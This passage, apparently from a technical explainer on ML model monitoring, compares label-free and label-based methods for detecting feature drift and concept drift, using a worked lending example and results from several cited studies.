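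No single distance is best for every change. Tan and colleagues simulated data with 100 features. When every feature's average moved by 0.04 standard deviations, corrected Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detected the change in all 100 simulations, while a test based on *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, the average log ratio of the two densities, missed it in 91. When the averages stayed the same but every pair of features became correlated at 0.07, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests missed the change in 98 simulations and the divergence test missed it in none. Tan and colleagues gave each method the same amount of computing, so the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, which need less computation, used 87,900 records and the divergence test only 10,000. More data could not have helped the Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests detect the correlations, because they examine each feature separately.

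### Changes that average out

Most detectors compare the records in two time windows, and can miss a regular cycle such as the December rise in debt. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2025) prove in *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* that, given unlimited data, such a detector misses a drift if and only if both windows have the same average distribution in every pair it compares.

One experiment ran an MMD test 500 times on 1,000-record streams with periodic drift. When the stream repeated every 100 records and the sliding windows were the same length, the smallest p-value in the stream was above 0.27 in about 90 per cent of runs, so the test showed no sign of drift. A fixed reference window of 100 records did no better. With a fixed reference window of 150 records, the p-value for the same stream was essentially zero, because that window held one and a half cycles and its average differed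 from that of a full cycle. Running detectors with different window lengths therefore removes many of these blind spots, and testing for dependence on the date removes them all.

The same property can be useful when a pattern is expected. In a water network, demand differs between weekdays and weekends, but engineers want an alarm only for leaks. One-day windows mostly detected weekends, while one-week windows mainly detected the leak. Likewise, the lender could compare whole years to avoid an alarm every December.

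### Predictions and their explanations

A lender can also apply the stability index or the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to the model's scores. The lender then monitors one number instead of many features, and ignores features that the model does not use. In *Explanation Shift*, Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023) shifted the distribution of a feature unrelated to the target. The change was obvious in the inputs, but the distribution of predictions stayed the same.

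The distribution of scores can also stay the same even when there are changes in features that the model does use. Suppose a model adds up two features, the first between 0 and 1 and the second between 1 and 2. If the two features swap ranges, the sums have the same distribution. Mougan and colleagues propose monitoring *feature attributions* instead, which use Shapley values to divide each prediction among the features. For an additive model with independent features, a feature's attribution is its coefficient times the difference between its value and its average. In the lender's model, the average score is 0.22, so high debt has an attribution of 0.70 − 0.22 = +0.48 and low debt has an attribution of −0.12.

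Their detector works in three steps:

1. Calculate the attributions for held-out reference records and for new records.
2. Train a classifier to tell the two sets of attributions apart.
3. Treat an AUROC clearly above 0.5 as an *explanation shift*, and read the classifier's coefficients to find the features responsible.

The attributions for a record add up to its score minus the average score, so any change in the distribution of scores also changes the attributions. But the attributions can change while the distribution of scores stays the same, as the swapped ranges show. In that example, an alarm based on attributions would have correctly detected a change in the model's behaviour, but the model's accuracy did not change because the true outcome was also the sum of the two features.

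Attributions are most useful when features interact. Mougan and colleagues trained a tree-based model to predict the product of two features, then raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on 50,000 records detected no significant shift in either feature (p-values of 0.33 and 0.60), but they did detect a shift in the attributions (p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁰). This advantage would disappear in an additive model, where each attribution is only a rescaled feature.

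Mougan Navarro (2025), in *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions*, compared monitoring feature attributions with other methods as the correlation between two features increased. The attribution signal had a correlation of 0.99 with this increase, compared with 0.97 for a distance between predictions and 0.18 for a classifier on the raw inputs. That classifier was a logistic regression, which cannot detect a change in correlation, so a more flexible one might have done much better. In another experiment, records from a previously unseen ethnic group gradually entered the data. Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the inputs tracked the group's share as well as the attributions did, with correlations of 0.99 and 0.98 respectively.

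In case B, the old model's attributions stay the same. Mougan Navarro shows that attributions reveal pure concept drift if one trains a second model on current outcomes. That model would score high-debt borrowers at 0.4 instead of 0.7, and their attribution would fall from +0.48 to +0.24. However, the lender could not train it without the missing labels.

### The share of uncertain cases

Many input changes are harmless because they occur where the model is confident and right. *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) describes MD3, a method meant to ignore such changes by counting only the records near the boundary between the classes. MD3 tracks the *margin density*, the share of records about which the classifier is uncertain. For a model with probability scores, a record counts as uncertain if its two class probabilities differ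 by no more than a chosen margin, typically 0.5. The lender's model is uncertain about high-debt borrowers, whose probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, but not about low-debt borrowers, whose probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. The margin density therefore rises from 0.2 in the reference period to 0.5 in case A.

After each record, MD3 updates a running average:

MDₜ = λ × MDₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ) × Sₜ

Here Sₜ is 1 for an uncertain record and 0 otherwise, and λ is slightly below 1, so older records gradually lose influence. If the average moves more than a set number of standard deviations from its reference value, in either direction, MD3 requests labels for the next batch of records. It retrains the model only if accuracy has fallen.

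On six datasets, Sethi and Kantardzic scrambled some of the features for one of the two classes. In separate tests, they scrambled the most informative quarter of the features to create a harmful change and the least informative quarter to create a harmless one. MD3 detected all six harmful changes with one false alarm, and did not flag any of the six harmless ones. A method that compares feature histograms also detected all the harmful changes, but it raised six false alarms in those tests and another 12 after the harmless changes. On four real security datasets, MD3 raised two false alarms and the histogram method raised seven.

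Sethi and Kantardzic write that MD3 can "vicariously track changes to P(Y|X)", but it can do so only when the inputs change too, as they did in the scrambled data. Their own synthetic examples include a worse failure. After a large shift in the inputs, the classifier's error rose by 0.5, but the margin density changed by only 0.05 because the records had landed far from the boundary on the wrong side, where the classifier misclassified them with high confidence.

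Average uncertainty can fail in the same way. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), adding random noise to borrowers' incomes and debts slightly reduced a credit model's average uncertainty, measured by entropy, from 0.765 to 0.736.

Another signal is how often two models disagree about the same record. Solozobov rates it as moderately able to detect concept drift, but it can do so only when the inputs also change or one model was trained on recent outcomes.

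### Estimating the error from the scores

If borrowers with a score of 0.7 have a 70 per cent chance of default, predicting default for them will be wrong 30 per cent of the time. *Confidence-based performance estimation*, which NannyML's software offers, averages these chances of error over the current records to estimate the error rate without labels. In case A the estimate is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.20, which is correct. In case B it is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.14, but the true error rate is 0.20, because the scores no longer match the default rates.

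| | Reference | Case A | Case B | Case C | Case D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population stability index | 0 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| MMD, squared | 0 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.045 |
| AUROC of old-or-new classifier | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.575 |
| Share of uncertain cases | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Error estimated from scores | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
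| True error | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

Of these signals, only the estimated error distinguishes the harmful feature drift in case A from the helpful feature drift in case D in the units the lender cares about. It exactly matches the true error in both cases. In case C, it captures the increase in error caused by the new mix of borrowers but misses the rest.

For the estimated error to stay accurate under covariate shift, the scores need to be right at each level of debt, not just on average. For example, a model that gives everyone the overall default rate, 0.22, is calibrated on average but useless, since it predicts that everyone will repay. In case A, its estimated error is still 0.22, while its true error is 0.40.

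Solozobov says that under concept drift the method typically makes a model look better than it is. It can also make a model look worse. If the default rates moved to 5 per cent at low debt and 90 per cent at high debt, the outcomes would be easier to predict and the true error would be 0.06, but the estimate would remain at 0.14.

Solozobov combined three kinds of signal (the distribution of scores, feature drift and uncertainty) and tested them on about 590,000 online payments. Adding noise to three features changed the combined score noticeably in all five monthly windows. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Solozobov compared each window with the same window before the noise was added, and a real monitor has no such clean copy. Relabelling frauds as legitimate, which cut the recorded fraud rate in the last window from 3.4 to 0.2 per cent, did not change the combined score in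 any window, because the score is calculated without labels.

### Learning from past drifts

A company that used to check its models with labels may have records of whether drift occurred in past episodes. Tan and colleagues propose using these records to set up a detector that works without labels. They run four tests on the inputs from each episode, then train a classifier to predict from the results whether drift occurred.

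They simulated 170 past episodes for training and 1,300 new ones for testing. The best classifier, a small neural network, was right 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 33 to 57.5 per cent for the single tests. But 1,200 of the test episodes contained drift, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have been right 92 per cent of the time. Combining the tests did detect more drifts, but with a false-alarm rate of 9 per cent, compared with 4 to 7 per cent for the single tests.

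All the simulated drifts were changes in the inputs, and their kinds and sizes were the same in training and testing. The experiment therefore did not test whether such a detector could learn which input changes come with concept drift. Even if it could, what it learned would apply only to causes of drift that recur.

### Are input alarms worth having?

Critics of input monitoring say most of its alarms are noise. Some occur when nothing has changed, as in Singh's simulation, and others when the change is real but harmless, as in case D. In the lending data of *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, the combined signal was already at its maximum, rated "critical", before the study added any drift. The inputs had probably changed since the reference period, but an alarm that is always on cannot reveal a new change. Singh warns that engineers begin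 to ignore or disable such alarms.

False alarms directly harm a model if they trigger automatic changes to it. *Does Better Drift Detection Always Yield Better Models?* (2026) studied models that learn continuously and restart from scratch after each alarm. Frequent false alarms raised the error in nearly all combinations of model and dataset, especially when the real drift was mild. On one dataset, a model that kept learning without restarting did about as well as one with perfect alarms.

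In their survey, Hinder and colleagues defend monitoring without labels as a way to find changes in a process, its surroundings or its sensors. A failing sensor needs replacing even if the model's error hasn't risen yet. The lender's equivalent is a broken data feed. Suppose the credit bureau's connection fails and every file shows low debt. The rule now predicts that everyone will repay, and its error rises from 0.14 to 0.22. The defaults that would reveal this may take up to a year to appear, but the absence of high-debt borrowers is obvious on the first day.

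A second argument for drift alarms is that they can flag inputs unlike the training data. If borrowers with very high debt start to appear, the model's score for them is a guess, however confident it looks. An alarm is useful even if the guess turns out to be good. Estimating the error from the scores would not help, because nobody has checked scores for such borrowers against outcomes.

The third argument is that a change in the inputs may be an early sign of something that also changes the concept. This was true of the recession but not of the price-comparison website, so the strength of the argument depends on the lender's evidence about what is causing the change.

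Monitoring feature drift is useful when an alarm leads someone to look at the data, and when the lender sets thresholds by the size of change that would matter. A field that suddenly goes blank is a reason to call the supplier that day, and a slow rise in average debt is a reason to find out who the new applicants are. Critics are right to object to systems that test hundreds of features for statistical significance and retrain the model after every alarm. They are also right that a lack of alarms doesn't show that the model still works well, particularly in fraud detection, where attackers try to make their payments look normal.

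## Signals that use labels, and how to combine the two

Once the lender knows which borrowers defaulted, it can track the model's overall error rate or compare the default rates of old and new borrowers with similar files. The error rate is easier to track, but only the comparison can separate concept drift from feature drift.

### Monitoring the error rate

Gama, Medas and colleagues introduced the best-known error monitor, the *Drift Detection Method* (DDM), in *Learning with Drift Detection* (2004). It assumes that the outcome arrives soon after each prediction. After i outcomes, the model's error rate so far is pᵢ, with a standard error of

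sᵢ = √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/i)

DDM records the values of p and s at the point where their sum was lowest, as p_min and s_min. It gives a warning when pᵢ + sᵢ reaches p_min + 2s_min and an alarm when the sum reaches p_min + 3s_min. After an alarm, it trains a new model on the examples that have arrived since the warning.

Suppose the lender's error rate is 0.14 over its first 1,000 outcomes. The standard error is 0.011, so the alarm level is 0.173. If the error rate for later borrowers is 0.20, the running average rises slowly because it still includes the first 1,000 outcomes. If the mistakes were evenly spaced, the warning would come after about 245 more outcomes and the alarm after about 660. If the lender had started with 10,000 outcomes, the alarm would come after about 1,340 more. Bayram and colleagues describe a variant, RDDM, that regularly discards old outcomes to avoid this loss of sensitivity.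 Another common monitor, ADWIN, keeps a window of recent outcomes and compares the error rates in its older and newer parts.

Gama and colleagues tested DDM on eight artificial datasets. In several of them, the labels were reversed while the input distribution stayed the same, so no test on the inputs could have detected the change. On one of these, a decision tree ended with an error rate of 0.081 with DDM and 0.490 without it. The gains were small for a simple linear model, and on three datasets DDM made it slightly worse. On electricity prices from New South Wales, a tree trained on the data that DDM selected had an error rate of 0.104 on the last day, compared with 0.187 for a tree trained on all the data. None of the 134 starting dates tried for the training data gave a lower error rate than DDM's selection.

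However, a rise in error does not show its cause. Cases A and B both raise the lender's error rate from 0.14 to 0.20, so DDM would respond to both in the same way, although a new model would help only in case B. DDM would also miss cases E and F, where default rates change but the error rate stays at 0.14. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) lists this among the weaknesses of error-based monitors, along with their need for labels and their sensitivity to noise.

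Some monitors track several error rates instead of one. Linear Four Rates, which Bayram and colleagues also describe, follows how often the model is right and wrong about each class. For the lender, this means tracking the shares of defaulters and of repayers that the rule flags:

| | Reference | Case A | Case B | Case E | Case F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
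| Share of defaulters flagged | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Share of repayers flagged | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| Default rate at low debt | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.025 |
| Default rate at high debt | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Cases E and F both change the shares flagged, so this monitor could detect both. But case A also changes the shares, without any concept drift, and label shift would leave them the same even though P(Y|X) had changed. Only the last two rows of the table change exactly when P(Y|X) does.

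### Comparing outcomes at the same inputs

When debt is the only input and has two levels, the lender can check whether P(Y|X) has changed by comparing the old and new default rates at each level. Few borrowers have identical files when there are many inputs, so the lender has to group similar borrowers or use a model to estimate default rates where data is sparse.

*General Frameworks for Conditional Two-Sample Testing* (2024) gives two ways to test whether P(Y|X) is the same in two samples. One is to test whether the outcome still depends on the period once the inputs are known. The other is to estimate how much more or less common each input has become (the density ratio), reweight the old records by that ratio, and use an ordinary test to compare them with the new data. *Nonparametric inference for ratios of densities* (2025) also estimates the density ratio first, then uses it in a permutation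 test.

In cases A and C, the second approach gives each old high-debt record a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. High-debt defaulters made up 0.14 of the old borrowers, so they make up 0.35 after reweighting. In case A they also make up 0.35 of current borrowers, so the test finds no concept drift. In case C they make up only 0.20, so the default rate among high-debt borrowers has fallen.

The lender can also compare two fitted models:

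1. Weight the old and new records towards the inputs that both periods share, as DISDE does.
2. Fit the same kind of model to each weighted set of records.
3. Average the absolute difference between the two models' predictions over the shared inputs.
4. Shuffle the dates among borrowers with similar inputs and repeat the calculation many times, to find out how large a difference chance alone would produce.

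In case C the difference is 0.317 × 0.3 = 0.095, and in case A it is zero. In case E it is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08, whereas DISDE's concept-drift part was zero because it compares the deployed model's mistakes, which balanced out. The weighting in the first step matters if the models are too simple for the data. Without it, the models could differ just because they were fitted to different kinds of borrower. In the last step, shuffling the dates among all borrowers would make this a test for joint drift, and case A would trigger it.

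A simpler check is to group borrowers by the model's score and compare default rates within each group over time. This tests whether the scores are still calibrated, which is often what the lender most wants to know. But borrowers with the same score may have quite different credit files, so a change in the mix of borrowers at a given score can change that group's default rate even if P(Y|X) is fixed.

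Cai and colleagues found a similar effect when they replaced the raw inputs with a neural network's internal representation of them. The network classified land use in satellite images. They trained it on images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. For an ordinary network, most of the extra loss on the later images came from a change in the distribution of representations. When they trained a network to make the representations of the two periods look alike, that part of the loss shrank, but the part due to a changed relation between representation and label grew, and the network did no better overall. The images and labels were the same for both networks, so the split between feature drift and concept drift depended on how the network represented the images.

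All of these comparisons become imprecise when recent labels are scarce. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) points out that many methods for explaining a change in performance give no confidence intervals, which matter most then.

### How many labels it takes

Suppose the lender knows its old error rate, p₀, and wants to detect a change to p₁. With a 5 per cent false-alarm rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change, the number of random labels it needs is about

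n = [1.96 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

The test is two-sided, so it also detects a fall. Detecting a rise from 0.14 to 0.20 takes about 290 labels (n), and detecting a rise half as large, to 0.17, takes about 1,100. If the lender also has to estimate the old rate from a sample, detecting the rise to 0.20 takes about 610 labels from each period.

In case B, all the change is among high-debt borrowers, where the rule's error rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6. If the lender labels only high-debt borrowers, it needs about 20 labels to detect the change. These labels also distinguish case B from case A, where the error rate at high debt is still 0.3. The lender could not distinguish the two cases using only the overall error rate from 290 random labels.

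How many labels targeting saves depends on whether the lender knows which group to check. Suppose there are ten groups of borrowers, each with an old error rate of 0.3, and the rate has risen to 0.6 in one of them. If the lender doesn't know which one, it has to test all ten, each at a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent to keep the overall rate at 5 per cent. That takes about 32 labels per group, or 320 in all. Targeted labels are therefore most useful when the lender already suspects a cause, such as a new competitor for one kind of customer.

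*Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) describes CDSeer, a method that spreads a few labels over all the data. CDSeer divides the most recent 1,000 records into clusters, and an expert labels one record from each. The expert can swap a record for another from the same cluster that is easier to label. CDSeer keeps the latest 15 labels, extends them to neighbouring records and trains an "inspector" model on the result. It then monitors how often the inspector's predictions differ from the deployed model's.

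CDSeer collects labels even when the inputs have not changed, so it can detect pure concept drift. On three datasets with known concept drift and no feature drift, it detected 80 to 100 per cent of the drifts using labels for 0.6 per cent of the records. Between 48 and 71 per cent of its alarms were correct. An error monitor with labels for every record detected 50 to 100 per cent of the drifts and raised no false alarms.

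Two of those datasets are synthetic, with labels that follow a simple formula. Loan repayment is much noisier. If three of the 15 remembered borrowers had high debt, there would be about a one-in-five chance that at least two of them repaid even without drift, and the inspector might then learn the wrong pattern. A lender would need to remember many more than 15 outcomes.

### Late outcomes

An expert can label an image on request, but a lender has to wait to learn whether a new loan will default. Solozobov gives typical delays of days or weeks for card fraud, months to years for insurance claims, and sometimes years for clinical predictions. Regulated firms also take time to test and approve a new model. The gap between suspecting a problem and confirming it from outcomes can be six months or longer.

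Some outcomes arrive sooner than others, which can bias early figures. If the lender records a default when it happens but a repayment only at the end of the year, every outcome recorded in the first six months is a default. To avoid this bias, the lender can compare loans of the same age. For example, it can compare the share of this spring's loans in default after three months with the same share for last spring's loans. The lender should also watch its older loans, because a recession that begins in June affects people who borrowed in January as well as new applicants.

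Partial outcomes can shorten the wait. Suppose 40 per cent of eventual defaulters miss a payment in their first three months, compared with 5 per cent of those who eventually repay. In the reference period, 29.5 per cent of high-debt borrowers miss an early payment (0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.05). In case B, the figure falls to 19 per cent. Detecting the change takes about 140 high-debt loans instead of 20, but the lender can do it after three months instead of twelve.

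This works only while the relation between missed payments and default stays the same. If the lender introduced payment holidays, fewer people would miss a payment, and high-debt borrowers would look safer than they were. The lender can test the relation only on loans old enough to have final outcomes, so it would not notice a recent change for a while.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

So far, the lender has charged expected defaulters more instead of refusing them. If it refused every high-debt applicant, it would never learn whether they would have repaid. In case B, 60 per cent of them would now repay, but the lender would see only low-debt borrowers, whose default rate is still 10 per cent. It could go on refusing good customers indefinitely without any sign of a problem. The same happens when a fraud system blocks payments, since the firm may never find out which were genuine.

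The lender can address this directly by accepting a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would refuse. About 20 high-debt loans would be enough to detect case B. If nothing had changed, the lender should expect to lose money on 14 of the 20 through default. It can reduce this cost by making the loans small, although people may repay a small loan more reliably than a large one.

Credit bureau records may show how refused applicants repaid other lenders. Using these records costs less, but those loans had different terms, and some applicants will have found no lender at all. It is also risky to rely on the few high-debt applicants whom a loan officer approved as exceptions. The officer probably saw something reassuring that is not in the file, so these applicants' default rate would understate the risk of the rest.

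### Asking for labels only after an alarm

When labels are expensive, one can monitor the inputs and request labels only after an alarm. MD3 works this way, as do two methods from *Request-and-Reverify* (Yu, Wang and Príncipe, 2018). The first tracks the classifier's uncertainty, and the second tests each feature separately. After an alarm, each method requests labels for the surrounding records and runs a second test to confirm or reject the drift.

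On a stream of newsgroup messages, the method based on uncertainty detected every drift without a false alarm. It used 31 per cent of the labels and achieved an accuracy of 85 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for DDM with all the labels. The method that tests features detected no drift on the same stream. It requested no labels, and its accuracy was 57 per cent, the same as for a model that was never updated.

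Both methods missed the drift in a synthetic dataset where P(Y|X) changed but P(X) did not. They raised no alarms and requested no labels, while DDM scored 0.94 out of 1 on the study's measure of detection. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. A lender that saves labels this way would not check outcomes when P(Y|X) changes alone, even though only outcomes could reveal that change.

One of the second tests compares the joint distribution of each feature and the label between periods. The other checks whether a model trained on one period does unusually well or badly on the other period. Given enough labels, both tests would confirm a drift in case A, even though P(Y|X) is the same. A second test for concept drift should instead compare outcomes at matched inputs.

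A lender can cover the blind spot by spending part of its labelling budget on a small random sample every month, whether or not the inputs have changed, and the rest on investigating alarms. The random sample also gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. If the lender labelled only uncertain cases, their error rate would be higher than the average for all borrowers, and the lender would have to reweight them to correct for this.

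### Do windows create the drift they detect?

Most detectors compare an earlier window of data with a later one. Gower-Winter, Groen and Krempl (2026), in *The Window Dilemma*, argue that what a detector finds depends on where the windows begin and end, and may not match the actual change. In their example, the average of a quantity rises steadily from 0 to 10. If one window covers the first half of the period and the other the second half, their averages are 2.5 and 7.5, so the measured change is 5, half the real one. The two averages would still differ by 5 if the dividing line were moved.

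The lender would have the same problem if the default rate at high debt fell gradually from 70 to 40 per cent over a year. Comparing the two halves of the year would show a fall from 62.5 to 47.5 per cent. Comparing the first month with the last would come much closer to the full change, but each window would have only a sixth as much data.

Gower-Winter and colleagues also call drift detection "ill-posed", because usually nobody can verify when drift occurred in real data. A model that improves after drift alarms may have improved only because it was retrained often. They compared detectors with simple retraining schedules on 11 streams of real or partly real data. Random forests (collections of decision trees) retrained at regular intervals had median ranks of 3 and 4 among the methods tested, while simpler models that restarted after a drift alarm had median ranks between 9 and 16.

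Most of that gap probably comes from the type of model, as forests are usually more accurate than single trees. For the same simple model, restarting after alarms gave median ranks of 9 to 16, similar to the 12 to 13 from restarting on a schedule. A fairer comparison used two forests that learn continuously, one with built-in drift detectors. When both had to update in batches like the scheduled forests, one of the scheduled forests had the highest accuracy on all 11 streams.

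Before using a drift detector to decide when to retrain, teams should therefore check that it does better than retraining on a fixed schedule. But a schedule can't replace monitoring altogether. If a broken feed marks every applicant as low-debt, a model retrained on schedule will learn to ignore debt. Gower-Winter and colleagues also see a use for detection, but they want it to identify where and how the data have changed, as well as when.

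### Models that repair themselves before the alarm

An error monitor can miss drift when the model learns from each new outcome. In *The Blind Spot Paradox*, Minato, Popineau and colleagues (2026) studied monitors that add up how far the error rate exceeds its usual level and raise an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Suppose the lender's error rate jumps from 0.14 to 0.20, the monitor ignores the first 0.01 of any excess, and its threshold is 50. Each outcome adds 0.05 on average, so the alarm takes about 1,000 outcomes. If the model learns the new pattern after 300 outcomes, the total reaches only about 15 before it starts to fall.

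In their simulations, such a monitor detected 932 of 1,080 drifts when applied to a single decision tree that adapts slowly, and none when applied to an adaptive random forest. Large drifts could be harder to detect than moderate ones because the forest adapted to them faster. At one threshold, the monitor detected 92 per cent of drifts that initially raised the error rate by about 0.33, but only 4 per cent of those that raised it by 0.50. ADWIN, which compares windows instead of accumulating errors, detected 1,063 of the 1,080 drifts with the same forest.

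Even if the model has already recovered from a drift that raised no alarm, the lender may want to know that its customers have changed, since its prices and other models may depend on the old pattern. Minato and colleagues suggest monitoring a forest without the built-in detectors that replace outdated trees. Monitoring this forest restored most of the detections, but after the most severe drift it was about 24 percentage points less accurate than the adaptive forest. A lender could avoid this loss of accuracy by using the adaptive model for decisions and running a frozen copy alongside it only for monitoring.

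This blind spot requires fast labels. A model that waits a year for outcomes cannot correct itself before anyone notices.

### Reading the signals together

The table combines three questions. Have the inputs changed? Has the error rate changed? Have outcomes changed among borrowers with matching inputs?

| Inputs | Error | Outcomes at matched inputs | Likely reading | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
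| same | same | same | no drift large enough to detect | leave the model alone |
| changed | same | same | harmless feature drift | rule out a data fault, then leave the model alone |
| changed | changed | same | covariate shift (cases A and D) | reweight the old data and refit if the model is simple or saw few such cases; otherwise leave it alone or look for a better feature |
| same | changed | changed | pure concept drift (case B) | retrain on recent data, or add a missing feature if the cause is likely to recur |
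| same | same | changed | concept drift whose effects on error cancel out (cases E and F) | recalibrate, and retrain if the best decisions have changed |
| changed | same | changed | both drifts, with effects on error that cancel out | recalibrate or retrain |
| changed | changed | changed | a data fault, or both drifts (case C) | repair the data pipeline if it is at fault; otherwise retrain or add a missing feature |
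| same | changed | same | chance, groups that are too broad, or a change to the model itself | check which version is running, then collect more labels |
| new kinds of case | either | no old cases to compare | inputs outside the old support | collect labels for the new cases |

"Same" means only that a test with enough data found no change large enough to matter. With 20 labels, most changes in the overall error rate would go unnoticed.

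A data fault can look like both kinds of drift at once. If a broken feed marks everyone as low-debt, the inputs and the error rate change, and the default rate among borrowers recorded as low-debt rises from 10 to 22 per cent. Retraining would be the wrong response, so it makes sense to check the pipeline first whenever the inputs change suddenly.

Cai and colleagues tried three of these remedies on census data, with a model that predicts whether someone has a job. When they trained it on data from West Virginia without information on education, its accuracy in Maryland was 61 per cent, and DISDE attributed much of the loss to concept drift. Adding education to the inputs raised the accuracy to 70 per cent without any training data from Maryland. When the training data contained too many people aged 25 or under, reweighting raised accuracy on the general population from 69 to 80 per cent.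 When the training data contained nobody over 25, reweighting was impossible, and collecting data from all ages raised accuracy from 66 to 73 per cent. The researchers created these problems themselves and did not report how the wrong remedy would have done in each case, so the results illustrate the table's advice but do not test it.

### The table with fast labels

For example, a taxi firm that predicts whether a ride will take more than 30 minutes learns each outcome when the ride ends. With 10,000 rides a day, it collects 290 labels in about 40 minutes, so neither the cost nor the delay of labels is a problem.

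One morning a bridge closes. Passengers request the same journeys as usual, but the error rate rises, and rides across the river take more than 30 minutes far more often. Rides elsewhere have not changed. This is pure concept drift. The firm could retrain on the latest rides, but the model would be wrong again when the bridge reopened. Adding a field for road closures is better if the old data include enough closures to learn from. In the meantime, the firm can correct its predictions for river crossings by hand.

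A week later, a trade fair brings many more rides to the airport. These rides are hard to predict because they often take close to 30 minutes. The inputs and the error rate both change, but rides on each route take as long as before. The firm can leave the model unchanged, although an error monitor would raise the same alarm as it did for the bridge.

### The table with labels a year late

The lender makes 1,000 loans a month and learns the final outcomes a year later. Suppose case C occurs, so that high-debt borrowers become more common and also safer. In the first month, the lender sees 500 high-debt borrowers instead of 200. It checks the bureau's feed and its own application form and finds no fault. The error rate estimated from the scores rises to 0.20, but that estimate assumes the old default rates still apply. The lender cannot yet tell covariate shift alone from both drifts together,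 so it has no good reason to retrain.

Three months later, 95 of those 500 high-debt borrowers have missed a payment. At the old rate of 29.5 per cent, the lender would have expected about 148. If missed payments still have the same relation to default, the default rate d satisfies

0.40d + 0.05(1 − d) = 0.19

which gives d = 0.40, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 0.30 to 0.50. The concept has probably drifted too. The lender can recalibrate the score for high-debt borrowers from 0.7 to about 0.4 and stop charging them as expected defaulters. It should wait for the final outcomes before training a new model.

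In case B, no input alarm would prompt the investigation. The lender would still have 200 high-debt loans from the first month, and after three months about 38 of those borrowers would have missed a payment instead of the expected 59. The lender would see this nine months before the final outcomes arrived, but only if it checked early payments every month, whether or not the inputs had changed.
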